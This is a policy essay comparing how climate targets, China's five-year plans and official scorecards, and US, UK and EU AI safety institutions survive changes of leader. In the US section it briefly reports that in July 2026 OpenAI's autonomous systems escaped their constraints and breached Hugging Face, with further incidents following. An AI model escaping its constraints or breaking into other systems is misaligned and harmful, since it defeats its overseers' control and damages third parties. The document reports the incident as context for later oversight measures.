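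The more serious complaint is that the ruling was undemocratic, because judges whom voters could not remove overruled the 20 per cent target chosen by elected governments. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands accepted that government and parliament have wide discretion over climate policy. It held that judges decide only whether politicians have stayed within the law, and that protecting rights against the government is an essential part of a democratic state. It also denied that it was ordering parliament to legislate. Dutch judges may not dictate what a statute says, but they may order the state to reach a result and let it choose the laws to do so.

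The German judges argued that the constitution binds the legislature to protect the environment partly because politics runs on election cycles and the people whom climate change will affect most have no voice in it. This is persuasive in Germany, where legislators put the duty into the constitution, but less so in the Netherlands, where judges derived it from a general human rights treaty that does not mention the climate. Dutch voters who disagree cannot simply elect a parliament to repeal the duty, as British voters can with the Climate Change Act.

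Judges also have no means of forcing a government to act. The order in *Urgenda* carried no fine, and the Swiss parliament rejected a judgment without penalty. International IDEA warns that relying too heavily on judges can provoke a political backlash, and that people may lose faith in democracy if governments ignore the rulings. Courts usually respond by setting a deadline and letting the government choose how to comply. This works where ministers would find open defiance embarrassing. A study that Setzer and Higham cite suggests that courts can improve compliance by supervising the case afterwards, using expert advisers and setting staged benchmarks. British judges, who have twice rejected ministers' net zero plans, get similar help from the Climate Change Committee.

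### What a court needs

The results follow a pattern. Claimants tended to win when judges could point to a measure that someone else had already set.

| Case | Measure available to the judges | What the judges required | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Urgenda*, Netherlands | IPCC range of 25 to 40 per cent, and the state's former 30 per cent target | A cut of at least 25 per cent by 2020 | Target narrowly met, then missed |
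| *Neubauer*, Germany | Paris temperature goal in German law, and an official estimate of remaining emissions | A detailed path after 2030 | Stricter targets, then weaker duties on ministers |
| *KlimaSeniorinnen*, Switzerland | The country's missed 2020 target | A quantified limit on emissions | Parliament rejected the ruling |
| South Korean climate case | Legal promise of neutrality by 2050 | Figures for 2031 to 2049 | A target for 2035, with the full path harder to secure |
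| *Held*, Montana | State constitutional right | An end to the ban on considering emissions | New legislation narrowed the reviews |
| *Juliana*, United States | None in federal law | Nothing, because judges dismissed the case | Case ended in 2025 |

When governments have already endorsed a scientific benchmark, judges can rely on it instead of choosing between rival experts. Building one for the climate took decades. The IPCC's member governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line, so they find it hard to dispute the findings in court. The Dutch state, for example, conceded nearly all the science before the argument began.

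When a target is already in law, a judge can require the government's plans to be consistent with it. This is a modest demand, which explains why the rulings in Germany and South Korea dealt with years without targets and not with the level of ambition. Relying on the target also limits what courts can protect, because if a new parliament lowers it, judges can enforce the higher one only if a constitution or treaty still requires it. Governments may conclude that precise promises create legal risk, and make vaguer ones.

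## China's five-year plans: binding targets and the evaluation of officials

Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so they cannot hold the country's leaders to a long-term target. The Party instead relies on its own hierarchy. Officials accept responsibility in writing for a share of each important target, and their superiors score them on the result.

China has issued five-year plans since 1953. The early ones followed the Soviet model and fixed the output of goods such as steel. Market reforms after 1978 ended most of that control. The plans now set priorities for the whole government, with a short list of numerical targets.

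### How a plan reaches a county

The Party settles the main content before the legislature sees it. Work on the 15th plan, for 2026 to 2030, began in January 2025, when the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, set up a drafting group. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and China's president, led the group, according to *关于《中共中央关于制定国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划的建议》的说明*, his speech presenting the draft. Six teams visited twelve provinces, and ministries studied 35 topics. An online consultation drew more than three million comments, from which officials extracted about 1,500 suggestions. The Party's Central Committee adopted the proposal in October 2025.

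The State Council, China's cabinet, then expanded the proposal into a full plan. *Plenums and Plans in China* (Harris, 2026) traces the plan back to the Central Committee's guidelines, and the guidelines to priorities that Party leaders had announced earlier. The *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists lagging rural areas, pressure on jobs and incomes, and hidden risks in key fields. The final plan lists the same problems in nearly the same words.

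The National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the plan on 12 March 2026. It has never rejected a five-year plan. The same day it passed a National Development Planning Law, which took effect at once (Caixin, *China Enacts Law to Codify National Development Planning*, 2026). The law turns established practice into legal rules, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026).

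Ministries then write plans for their own subjects. Patel and Liu (2026), in *What China's dozens of 'five-year plans' say about climate and energy*, counted 72 national plans by September 2026, almost three-quarters of which covered climate or energy. Provinces also write plans, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the national planning agency, checks that they fit the national plan. Provinces guide cities and counties in the same way. Xuancheng, a city in Anhui province, cited a meeting of the Central Committee and then one of the provincial Party committee as the basis for its 2001 to 2005 plan (Xuancheng city government, *宣城市国民经济社会发展第十个五年计划纲要*, 2001).

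The government adds a contract for its most important targets. A ministry divides the national target among the provinces, and each provincial government signs a "target responsibility contract" for its share. Provinces then divide their shares among cities, which divide theirs among counties and large companies. Each level tends to add a safety margin, so a county may face a higher target than the country as a whole. The target stays with the post, so a new governor inherits the previous governor's contract.

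### Binding and expected targets

The 11th plan, for 2006 to 2010, was the first to formally distinguish targets a government had to meet from those it only hoped to meet. Of its 22 main indicators, 14 were expected and 8 were binding. Expected targets, such as economic growth, depend mainly on companies and households, and the government's job is to create favourable conditions. Binding targets are commitments that the government must meet with its own money and powers. The first eight included targets for farmland, forest cover, pollution and the energy used per unit of economic output.

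The change followed a conspicuous failure to control sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal that causes acid rain. CECC's *CCP's 11th Five-Year Program Proposal (Chinese Text)* (2005) reproduces the Central Committee's statement that year that China had met the 10th plan's main development targets ahead of schedule. Growth had beaten expectations, but China was about to miss the plan's sulphur dioxide target by a wide margin. Officials had pursued the goals that brought them revenue and credit, and nobody in particular was held responsible for the others.

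Expected targets can also strongly influence officials. Growth has always been an expected target, yet for decades local officials competed harder over it than over anything else because they believed their superiors rewarded it. A target's label determines whether the state assigns formal responsibility for it, but officials also respond to what they think their superiors value.

### How superiors score officials

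Party committees manage the careers of officials one level below them, so a provincial committee appoints and assesses the leaders of its cities. Each year it compares their results with their assigned targets. Maria Edin's *State Capacity and Local Agent Control in China* (2003), a study of township governments, found three grades of target. Soft targets counted for little, while meeting hard targets, such as tax revenue, brought bonuses and influenced promotion. A few priority targets carried a veto, meaning that missing one cancelled out success on the others.

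A strong result in one area can earn enough points to make up for a weak one elsewhere, but failing a target that carries a veto cancels an official's other achievements. Suppose public order carries a veto, and a county leader scores 92 out of 100 points in a year when a riot breaks out in the county. The leader counts as having failed for the year, receives no bonus or award, and has little chance of promotion.

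The State Council combined the two methods in 2007, when it adopted a scorecard for how well provinces saved energy. Meeting the numerical target earned 40 points, and carrying out measures such as closing inefficient plants earned up to 60. A province needed 60 points to pass, but it failed regardless of its total if it missed the numerical target. The leaders of a failing province were ineligible for awards that year and had to explain themselves to the State Council, and the central government stopped approving new energy-intensive projects there.

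The birth limits that China imposed from about 1980 show how strongly a veto can influence officials and how much harm it can do. Local leaders who exceeded their quota of births could lose everything they had earned by meeting other targets, and many resorted to forced abortions and sterilisations. The policy continued under four top leaders, and few long-term targets anywhere have outlasted so many changes of leader. It also continued well after the reason for it had gone, since fertility had fallen below replacement level in the early 1990s but the government did not allow all couples a second child until 2016.

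### Do good results win promotion?

The system can work only if officials believe that results affect their careers. *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou, 2005) compared economic growth during the tenures of 254 provincial Party secretaries and governors between 1979 and 1995 with what happened to each leader afterwards. Faster growth made promotion more likely and retirement or demotion less likely. Average growth over a leader's whole tenure mattered more than growth in the latest year, which suggests that superiors did not judge leaders on a single good year.

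Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu reached the opposite conclusion in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012). They collected the biographies of Central Committee members from 1982 to 2002 and estimated each member's rank in the Party, using a statistical method that allowed for gaps in the evidence. Economic growth in a member's province did not improve that rank at any of the Party congresses they studied. Education, provincial tax collection, and ties to top leaders through shared work, schooling or home region did improve it.

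Li and Zhou looked at whether provincial leaders moved to better posts, while Shih and his colleagues looked at standing within an elite whose members had already risen far. *Political Selection in China* (Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim, 2015) found that growth helped provincial leaders with connections to the top leadership more than those without. If so, a study that omits connections can find that performance matters on average but miss that it matters more for some leaders than for others.

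Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan (2018) compared officials in provinces, prefectures (the level between province and county) and counties in *Does Performance Matter?*. The link between economic results and promotion was strongest in the counties and weaker at higher levels. They argue that the Party can reward competence at the bottom, where officials pose no threat, but puts loyalty first when choosing people who could become rivals.

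This account is the most convincing of the three because it explains why the others disagree. It is also fairly encouraging for the plans, since counties and cities do most of the work of carrying them out. But all these studies are about growth, which is not a binding target. Jing Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Incentives and Outcomes*, found that Chinese city leaders who spent more on the environment were no more likely to be promoted, and may have been less likely. Their data cover the 2000s, when binding environmental targets were still new.

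### From a missed target to a met one

China has pursued the same goal for sulphur dioxide emissions with and without a binding target. It emitted 19.95 million tonnes in 2000, and the 10th plan set a target of a 10 per cent cut by 2005, to about 18 million tonnes. Emissions instead rose by 28 per cent to 25.49 million tonnes, about 7.5 million above the target. The country had built coal power stations much faster than the planners expected, and few of the stations removed sulphur from their smoke.

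The 11th plan set another 10 per cent cut and made it binding. Measured from the higher 2005 level, the target was 22.94 million tonnes by 2010. The State Council required Shanghai to cut emissions by about 26 per cent and required no cut from the poorer province of Gansu. The environmental agency signed contracts with provinces and the big state power companies.

Sulphur dioxide emissions fell 14 per cent between 2005 and 2010, to 21.85 million tonnes, although power stations burned far more coal. The main reason was that the share of coal-fired capacity with scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from smoke, rose from about 12 per cent to more than 80 per cent. Satellite measurements also showed a large fall in sulphur dioxide over Chinese power plants after 2007, so the improvement was real.

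Making the target binding was not the only reason emissions fell. Plants with scrubbers received an extra 0.015 yuan for each kilowatt-hour, and the government later cut that payment for plants that left the equipment switched off. With the same subsidy, an expected target might have worked nearly as well. Resetting the baseline also made the second target easier to meet. Emissions in 2010 met it, but they were still higher than in 2000 and well above the 10th plan's target for 2005.

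Saving energy proved harder. The 11th plan required energy intensity, the energy used per unit of economic output, to fall by about 20 per cent. By the end of 2009 it had fallen by about 15.6 per cent. Meeting the target required a further cut of 5.2 per cent in 2010, but in the first three months of that year energy intensity rose by 3.2 per cent, partly because stimulus spending after the financial crisis had revived steel and cement production.

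Provincial leaders had little time left to install better machinery, so some cut off electricity, forcing factories in several provinces to close for days at a time. In Anping, a county in Hebei province, officials also cut power to homes and a hospital, which the national planning agency condemned. Companies bought diesel generators, which pollute more and use fuel themselves, and diesel ran short that autumn. The country finished the period with a fall of 19.1 per cent, and the government said it had basically met the target.

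The planners wanted the economy to use less energy for the same output. Blackouts brought energy use per unit of output down to the target by December 2010, but did not make the economy more efficient in any way that would last into 2011. A five-year deadline encourages officials to think further ahead when a plan begins, but this effect reverses as the deadline approaches.

### Gaming the score

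Genia Kostka (2016), in *Command without Control*, finds that China's environmental targets are too rigid and encourage bursts of activity before a deadline, that the data are poor, and that no independent agency checks them. The officials who reported the numbers usually worked for the leaders being scored.

Some cities appear to have manipulated their air pollution data. From the early 2000s cities earned credit for "blue-sky days", when an air pollution index stood at 100 or less. Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, found suspicious gaps in the readings just above that line in about half of the cities they studied. The central government later replaced the cities' own reporting with automatic monitors. Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, found that reported levels of coarse dust particles jumped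 by 35 per cent as soon as cities switched. But in 2016 environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into the monitors' air intakes, and a court later jailed them.

Pollution also moved to where it would count against another province. In *Polluting Thy Neighbor* (2016), Hongbin Cai, Yuyu Chen and Qing Gong found that, after the central government ordered provinces to reduce river pollution in 2001, the county furthest downstream in each province had up to 20 per cent more water-polluting activity than otherwise similar counties. Waste from these downstream counties soon flowed into the next province.

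Scoring provinces on water quality at their borders reduced that problem, but only for the pollution being scored. *Water Pollution Progress at Borders* (Kahn, Li and Zhao, 2015) compares monitoring stations at provincial boundaries with stations elsewhere, before and after the government tied promotion to the results. It reports that chemical oxygen demand, the scored measure of organic waste, fell faster at the boundaries. Unscored pollutants, including some heavy metals, showed no such improvement, though they can be more dangerous to health.

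*Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (Guojun He, Shaoda Wang and Bing Zhang, 2020) found the same behaviour within short stretches of river. A monitoring station records only what flows down to it, so officials have reason to be strict with factories just upstream and lenient with those just downstream, though the factories should otherwise be alike. The paper estimates that polluting firms just upstream emitted at least 57 per cent less organic waste than those just downstream, and were at least 24 per cent less productive. The gap appeared only after the government linked promotion to water readings, and mostly in cities whose leaders still had good prospects of promotion. This is strong evidence that scoring changes officials' behaviour, and that they respond to the score rather than its purpose.

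Nitrogen oxides show how a problem can be neglected nationwide when officials are not scored on it. Like sulphur dioxide, they cause smog and acid rain, but the 11th plan set no target for them, and emissions kept rising. The 12th plan added a binding target, and emissions fell by more than 18 per cent in five years.

Party leaders know about these problems. In a 2026 campaign to curb short-termism and data manipulation, they told senior officials to adopt a "correct view of political performance", according to China Policy's *laying down the law*. Growth is no longer meant to be the primary measure, and social and environmental results get more weight. But the Party's personnel department gave a similar instruction in 2013, so officials may wait to see who is promoted before they believe this one.

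### Does a plan bind the leader?

Higher authorities use scores, contracts and vetoes to hold lower-level officials to a plan, but no court or elected opposition can hold the Central Committee to one. The planning law adds legal penalties for officials who fail to carry out a plan or who depart from it on their own authority. China Policy's *how consequential is China's new Planning Law?* describes a system in which Beijing writes the master plan and localities execute it.

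If an evaluation shows that the 15th plan needs adjusting, the State Council proposes the change and the Central Committee approves it before the legislature's standing committee votes, according to EUCLERA's English translation of the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. Xi Jinping led the drafting and also leads the Central Committee. The legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018.

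A five-year plan can fail to restrain a leader, as the second plan failed to restrain Mao Zedong. In 1956 a Party congress approved goals for that plan that included producing between 10.5 and 12 million tonnes of steel in 1962. In the summer of 1958 Mao's government demanded 10.7 million tonnes that same year, twice the output of 1957. Villagers melted down tools in backyard furnaces while crops went unharvested. The chain of command built to carry out the plan helped to spread Mao's mistake, as local officials anxious to please reported harvests that did not exist. The resulting famine killed tens of millions of people.

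Later leaders have been more careful, but they still adjust the numbers. The table compares the two main climate and energy targets with official results.

| Plan | Target for energy intensity | Result | Target for carbon intensity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 2006 to 2010 | about 20% | 19.1% | none | |
| 12th, 2011 to 2015 | 16% | 18.4% | 17% | 20% |
| 13th, 2016 to 2020 | 15% | about 13% | 18% | 18.8% |
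| 14th, 2021 to 2025 | 13.5% | 11.6% by 2024, on a narrower measure | 18% | 17.7% |
| 15th, 2026 to 2030 | not in the main table | | 17% | |

Carbon intensity is the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output. All the percentages are cuts over the plan's five years.

China missed the 13th plan's energy target partly because of the pandemic, and no national leader faced visible consequences. The 14th plan's target was in trouble by August 2021, when the planning agency gave nine provinces a red warning because their energy intensity was rising. Some of them restricted power to factories, and a coal shortage then led to much wider power cuts. That winter the leadership loosened the rules. It stopped counting new renewable energy and fuel used as a raw material towards limits on total energy use, and said it would assess energy intensity over the whole five years instead of each year.

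Officials later left raw materials and all non-fossil energy out of the intensity figure as well. The planning agency's reported fall of 11.6 per cent over the first four years uses this narrower measure. Total energy consumption rose from about 5 billion tonnes of coal equivalent in 2020 to about 6 billion in 2024, while the economy grew by a little under a quarter. On those figures, intensity by the original measure fell by only about 3 per cent. There is a good argument for the change, because a target that discourages wind and solar power works against the country's climate goals. But the government made it when it was on course to miss the target, and a provincial governor in that position could not have changed the measure.

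The carbon result is even harder to interpret. The 15th plan puts the fall for 2021 to 2025 at 17.7 per cent, just short of the target of 18. But the statistics bureau had reported falls of 3.8 per cent in 2021, 0.8 in 2022, none in 2023 and 3.4 in 2024, or about 8 per cent in all. Reaching 17.7 per cent would have required a fall of almost 11 per cent in 2025 alone, so revised data or a new method of counting is a far more likely explanation. The water quality figures are also inconsistent. According to the plan's opening chapter, more than 90 per cent of surface water was of good quality in the previous period, but the table of targets lists 80 per cent for 2025 and a target of 85 for 2030, so the two figures for the previous period cannot rest on the same measure.

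According to the plan, China nevertheless accomplished the 14th plan's principal objectives. Redefining a target is different from ignoring it, because leaders who felt no pressure to meet their published targets would have no need to change how progress is measured. A target therefore appears to be a reputational commitment, in Reeves's sense, for the top leadership, although the leadership can change its terms.

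The binding targets have also survived one change of leader. Hu Jintao's government introduced them in 2006, and Xi Jinping's kept them after he took over the Party in 2012. This was an easier test than the one facing Britain's Climate Change Act, because Xi had risen through the same hierarchy as Hu and had no rival party's programme to undo. A Chinese leader who wanted to abandon a target would meet less resistance than a British prime minister.

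### What the 15th plan requires

The 15th plan has 20 main indicators, and 8 of them are binding. The translation calls the other 12 "anticipatory", meaning expected.

| Binding target | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Average schooling of the working-age population | 11.3 years | 11.7 years |
| Carbon dioxide per unit of output | | 17% below 2025 |
| Share of energy from non-fossil sources | 21.7% | 25% |
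| Fine particles in city air, micrograms per cubic metre | 28 | below 27 |
| Surface water of good quality | 80% | 85% |
| Forest cover | 25.1% (2024) | 25.8% |
| Grain production capacity | 695 million tonnes | about 725 million tonnes |
| Energy production capacity, coal equivalent | 5.13 billion tonnes | 5.8 billion tonnes |

Several of these targets are modest. The carbon target, a 17 per cent cut in emissions per unit of output, leaves room for total emissions to rise by 3 per cent or more, according to analysts cited by Newsday (2026). If the economy grows by 4.5 per cent a year, it will be about 25 per cent larger in 2030, and a 17 per cent cut in carbon intensity would leave total emissions about 3 per cent higher. At 5 per cent growth they would be 6 per cent higher. The plan does not fix a growth rate for the five years, so the target does not limit total emissions. A separate climate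 plan promises controls on total emissions in key sectors as well as on carbon intensity (Xinhua's *China targets 17-pct cut in carbon intensity by 2030* (2026)).

The long-standing energy-intensity target is no longer in the plan's main table, but it remains in the planning system. Semafor's *China announces new climate targets in 5-year plan* (2026) reported that the plan drops the target. However, *15th Five Year Plan* (2026), a summary by the International Energy Agency, still lists a 10 per cent cut, and a later environmental plan includes energy intensity among its six binding indicators (Xinhua's *Building on green gains, roadmap charts next five years* (2026)). Demoting a target in this way makes it less prominent while avoiding the embarrassment of abolishing it.

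The draft plan mentioned AI more than 50 times, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence (AI)*. The government promises more computing power and will study whether to build "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. It wants faster progress in AI's basic theory and core technology, and will explore "pathways towards general AI", meaning systems with abilities as broad as a person's. An "AI+" programme will spread the technology through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government.

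A shorter passage covers AI safety. The government will improve AI laws and ethical guidelines and strengthen the existing algorithm registration, transparency rules and security assessments. It will also manage risk over an AI system's whole life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The Chinese text, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*, is slightly weaker than the translation here, since it commits the government only to promote the establishment of a system for managing these risks. Another passage supports a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

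None of the national plan's 20 indicators measures AI safety, and the passage on AI safety has no number, deadline or named official. AI development has no binding target of its own either, but it can help to meet two "expected", or non-binding, targets. Spending on research should grow by more than 7 per cent a year, and the core digital industries should rise from 10.5 to 12.5 per cent of the economy. A mayor can point to both targets when attracting an AI company, but has nothing comparable to show for insisting on a careful security assessment.

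Some safety duties outside the table are stricter. The plan's last chapter requires the state to assign responsibility for binding indicators and for tasks concerning public services, the environment and security. Local Party and government leaders are jointly responsible for workplace safety, and they share similar responsibility for farmland and food supply. After a serious workplace accident, investigators trace responsibility up the chain of command. The drafters could have attached the same duty to AI, but they placed AI safety in the part of the plan on digital development, where no such rule applies. A ministry could still add a scored item on AI safety to its own plan, and the Central Committee could add one to the national plan at the regular mid-term evaluation, due around 2028.

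## AI safety bodies and rules that have already met a change of leader

China's plan contains only general promises on AI safety. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union made more specific commitments from 2023. Each set up a body to examine frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and each changed leaders within fifteen months. Several American states then passed their own laws.

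### An order and an institute in the United States

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. Biden's order used a 1950 law on defence production to make companies tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. It also set agencies many tasks with deadlines. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), agencies reported finishing all the tasks due within 270 days on schedule.

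Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The duty to report training runs ended with it, because Congress had never written that duty into law. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in November 2023, had no basis in statute either, but it outlasted the order. It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department, and tested models under voluntary agreements with their developers. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that censorship and regulations had been used "under the guise of national security", according to Investing News Network's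 *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

The new mission put American competitiveness and foreign threats first, but the centre kept voluntary agreements with developers and still evaluated models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks. Much of the technical work therefore continued once officials described it as security instead of safety. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the institute's consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations also dropped "safety" from its name about a year later but kept some of its earlier work, including a group on chemical and biological security. FedScoop found no public record of what the consortium had achieved under either president, so its survival may not mean much.

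### The turn back in 2026

Trump moved part of the way back towards oversight in his second year. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to submit their most advanced models for a government security review before release. The White House had planned a signing ceremony for 21 May but postponed it over fears that the draft would hurt American competitiveness. The final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

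*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a note by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. The National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, will run classified tests, but companies can decline to take part. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to license models or require permits.

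The administration could be much tougher when it chose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force the AI developer Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to limit the release of its next model. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) note in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the administration lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations.

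The export controls do rest on a 2018 statute, but Congress wrote it mainly to govern trade. The statute does not require officials to restrict a dangerous model, or to explain why they have stopped restricting one, and it exempts such decisions from most ordinary judicial review. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this style of government "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation. The June episode supports them on stability, since the restrictions did not last the summer even under the same president.

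### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In July 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems escaped their constraints and breached Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. More incidents followed, and pressure on the White House grew. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI.

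Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor will then assess the safeguards, and a board committee will receive the reports and see that problems are fixed. The accord names no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

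Companies had made some of these promises before. In 2023 Biden obtained voluntary commitments from fifteen companies, including a promise to have outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities before release. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. Five of the six companies in Trump's accord had signed Biden's commitments, and the sixth, xAI, had only just started in 2023. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023, but Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the 2026 meeting without signing. The companies that signed both may well have been sincere, but neither administration had a way to check whether they kept the 2023 commitments.

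On 4 October Trump announced a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on his social media platform. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. He has no background in the technology industry, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The force must keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, two jobs that may conflict. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

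The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). If the period began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. The president may then extend the work or transfer it elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, so even this president has not committed to keeping the force.

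Officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December, and the White House said that each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" for a board committee to review compliance by the same date (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). These dates make it easier for journalists and Congress to spot a company that falls behind, but there is no penalty for missing them.

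By October the government's own testing body had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November the centre had stopped publishing its assessments and had no permanent director, according to *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, from the aggregator HeadTopics. Its first director of 2026 lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months. Its budget is about $10 million a year.

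None of the 2026 measures has its own statute. In June the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would give the centre one (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). In late November he and other House Republicans still hoped to pass AI legislation that would establish the centre by law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. That would be ten times its current budget. A statute alone would not restore the centre's distance from the White House, but it would prevent a president from abolishing the centre by order.

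### The British institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the UK's AI Safety Institute in November 2023, alongside an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It grew out of a taskforce Sunak had created earlier that year with £100 million. Labour won the general election eight months later and kept the institute. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime rather than bias or freedom of speech.

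The institute kept its staff and continued testing frontier models, including under Andy Burnham, the third prime minister since it was founded. Its budget of about £66 million a year is several times that of its American counterpart. The budget pays for researchers the government could not easily replace, which gives a new minister a practical reason to keep the institute. The change of name also did less harm to the British institute than to the American one, because both parties wanted the British institute to do much the same work.

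Legally, though, the institute is no stronger than CAISSI. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory basis, so a minister could close it without a vote in Parliament, as Tony Abbott closed Australia's Climate Commission. It relies on developers to give it early access to their models voluntarily, and it cannot stop a release.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's programme, said the government would seek to legislate. It has not introduced a frontier AI bill, and the UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 does not list one. The change of government left the institute intact, but Labour has not given it the firmer legal basis the party promised.

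### The European Union's fixed dates

The EU's AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties begin on dates set in the text. The AI Office, which the European Commission created in January 2024, supervises general-purpose models. It is part of the Commission, the EU's executive, rather than an independent agency. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

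The June 2024 elections moved the European Parliament to the right, and a new Commission took office that December. Ursula von der Leyen remained its president, so the change was milder than in Washington. The new Commission soon made competitiveness its priority, and in November 2025 it proposed to delay parts of the AI Act, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late.

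The resulting amendment, known as the Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, but did not change the dates for frontier models.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
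| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Rules for high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The rules for high-risk uses would have applied automatically six days after the Omnibus took effect. Opponents of the rules had to win a majority in the Parliament and the support of most member states before that date, whereas Trump could end Biden's order with a signature. The fixed dates did not prevent the delay, but they forced the EU to decide on it in public and to set new dates.

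The duties on frontier models probably stayed in place because few companies bear their cost. High-risk rules affect many employers, banks and manufacturers across Europe, while the strictest duties on general-purpose models fall on a handful of developers, most of them American. This suggests the frontier rules are more likely to be weakened by pressure from the US government, which has complained about EU technology rules for years, than by pressure from European business.

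### The state laws and attempts to override them

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the frontier AI law SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. It also protects employees who disclose dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Illinois has gone further with a law that will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and that California will soon begin to approve and oversee organisations that verify AI risks.

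A president cannot revoke a state law, but Congress can override one with a federal law, and the technology industry has asked it to. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (Lathrop GPM, 2026) describes the June 2026 order as building on this one. The department has since joined a suit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). That law does not address catastrophic risk, so the outcome may not affect SB 53.

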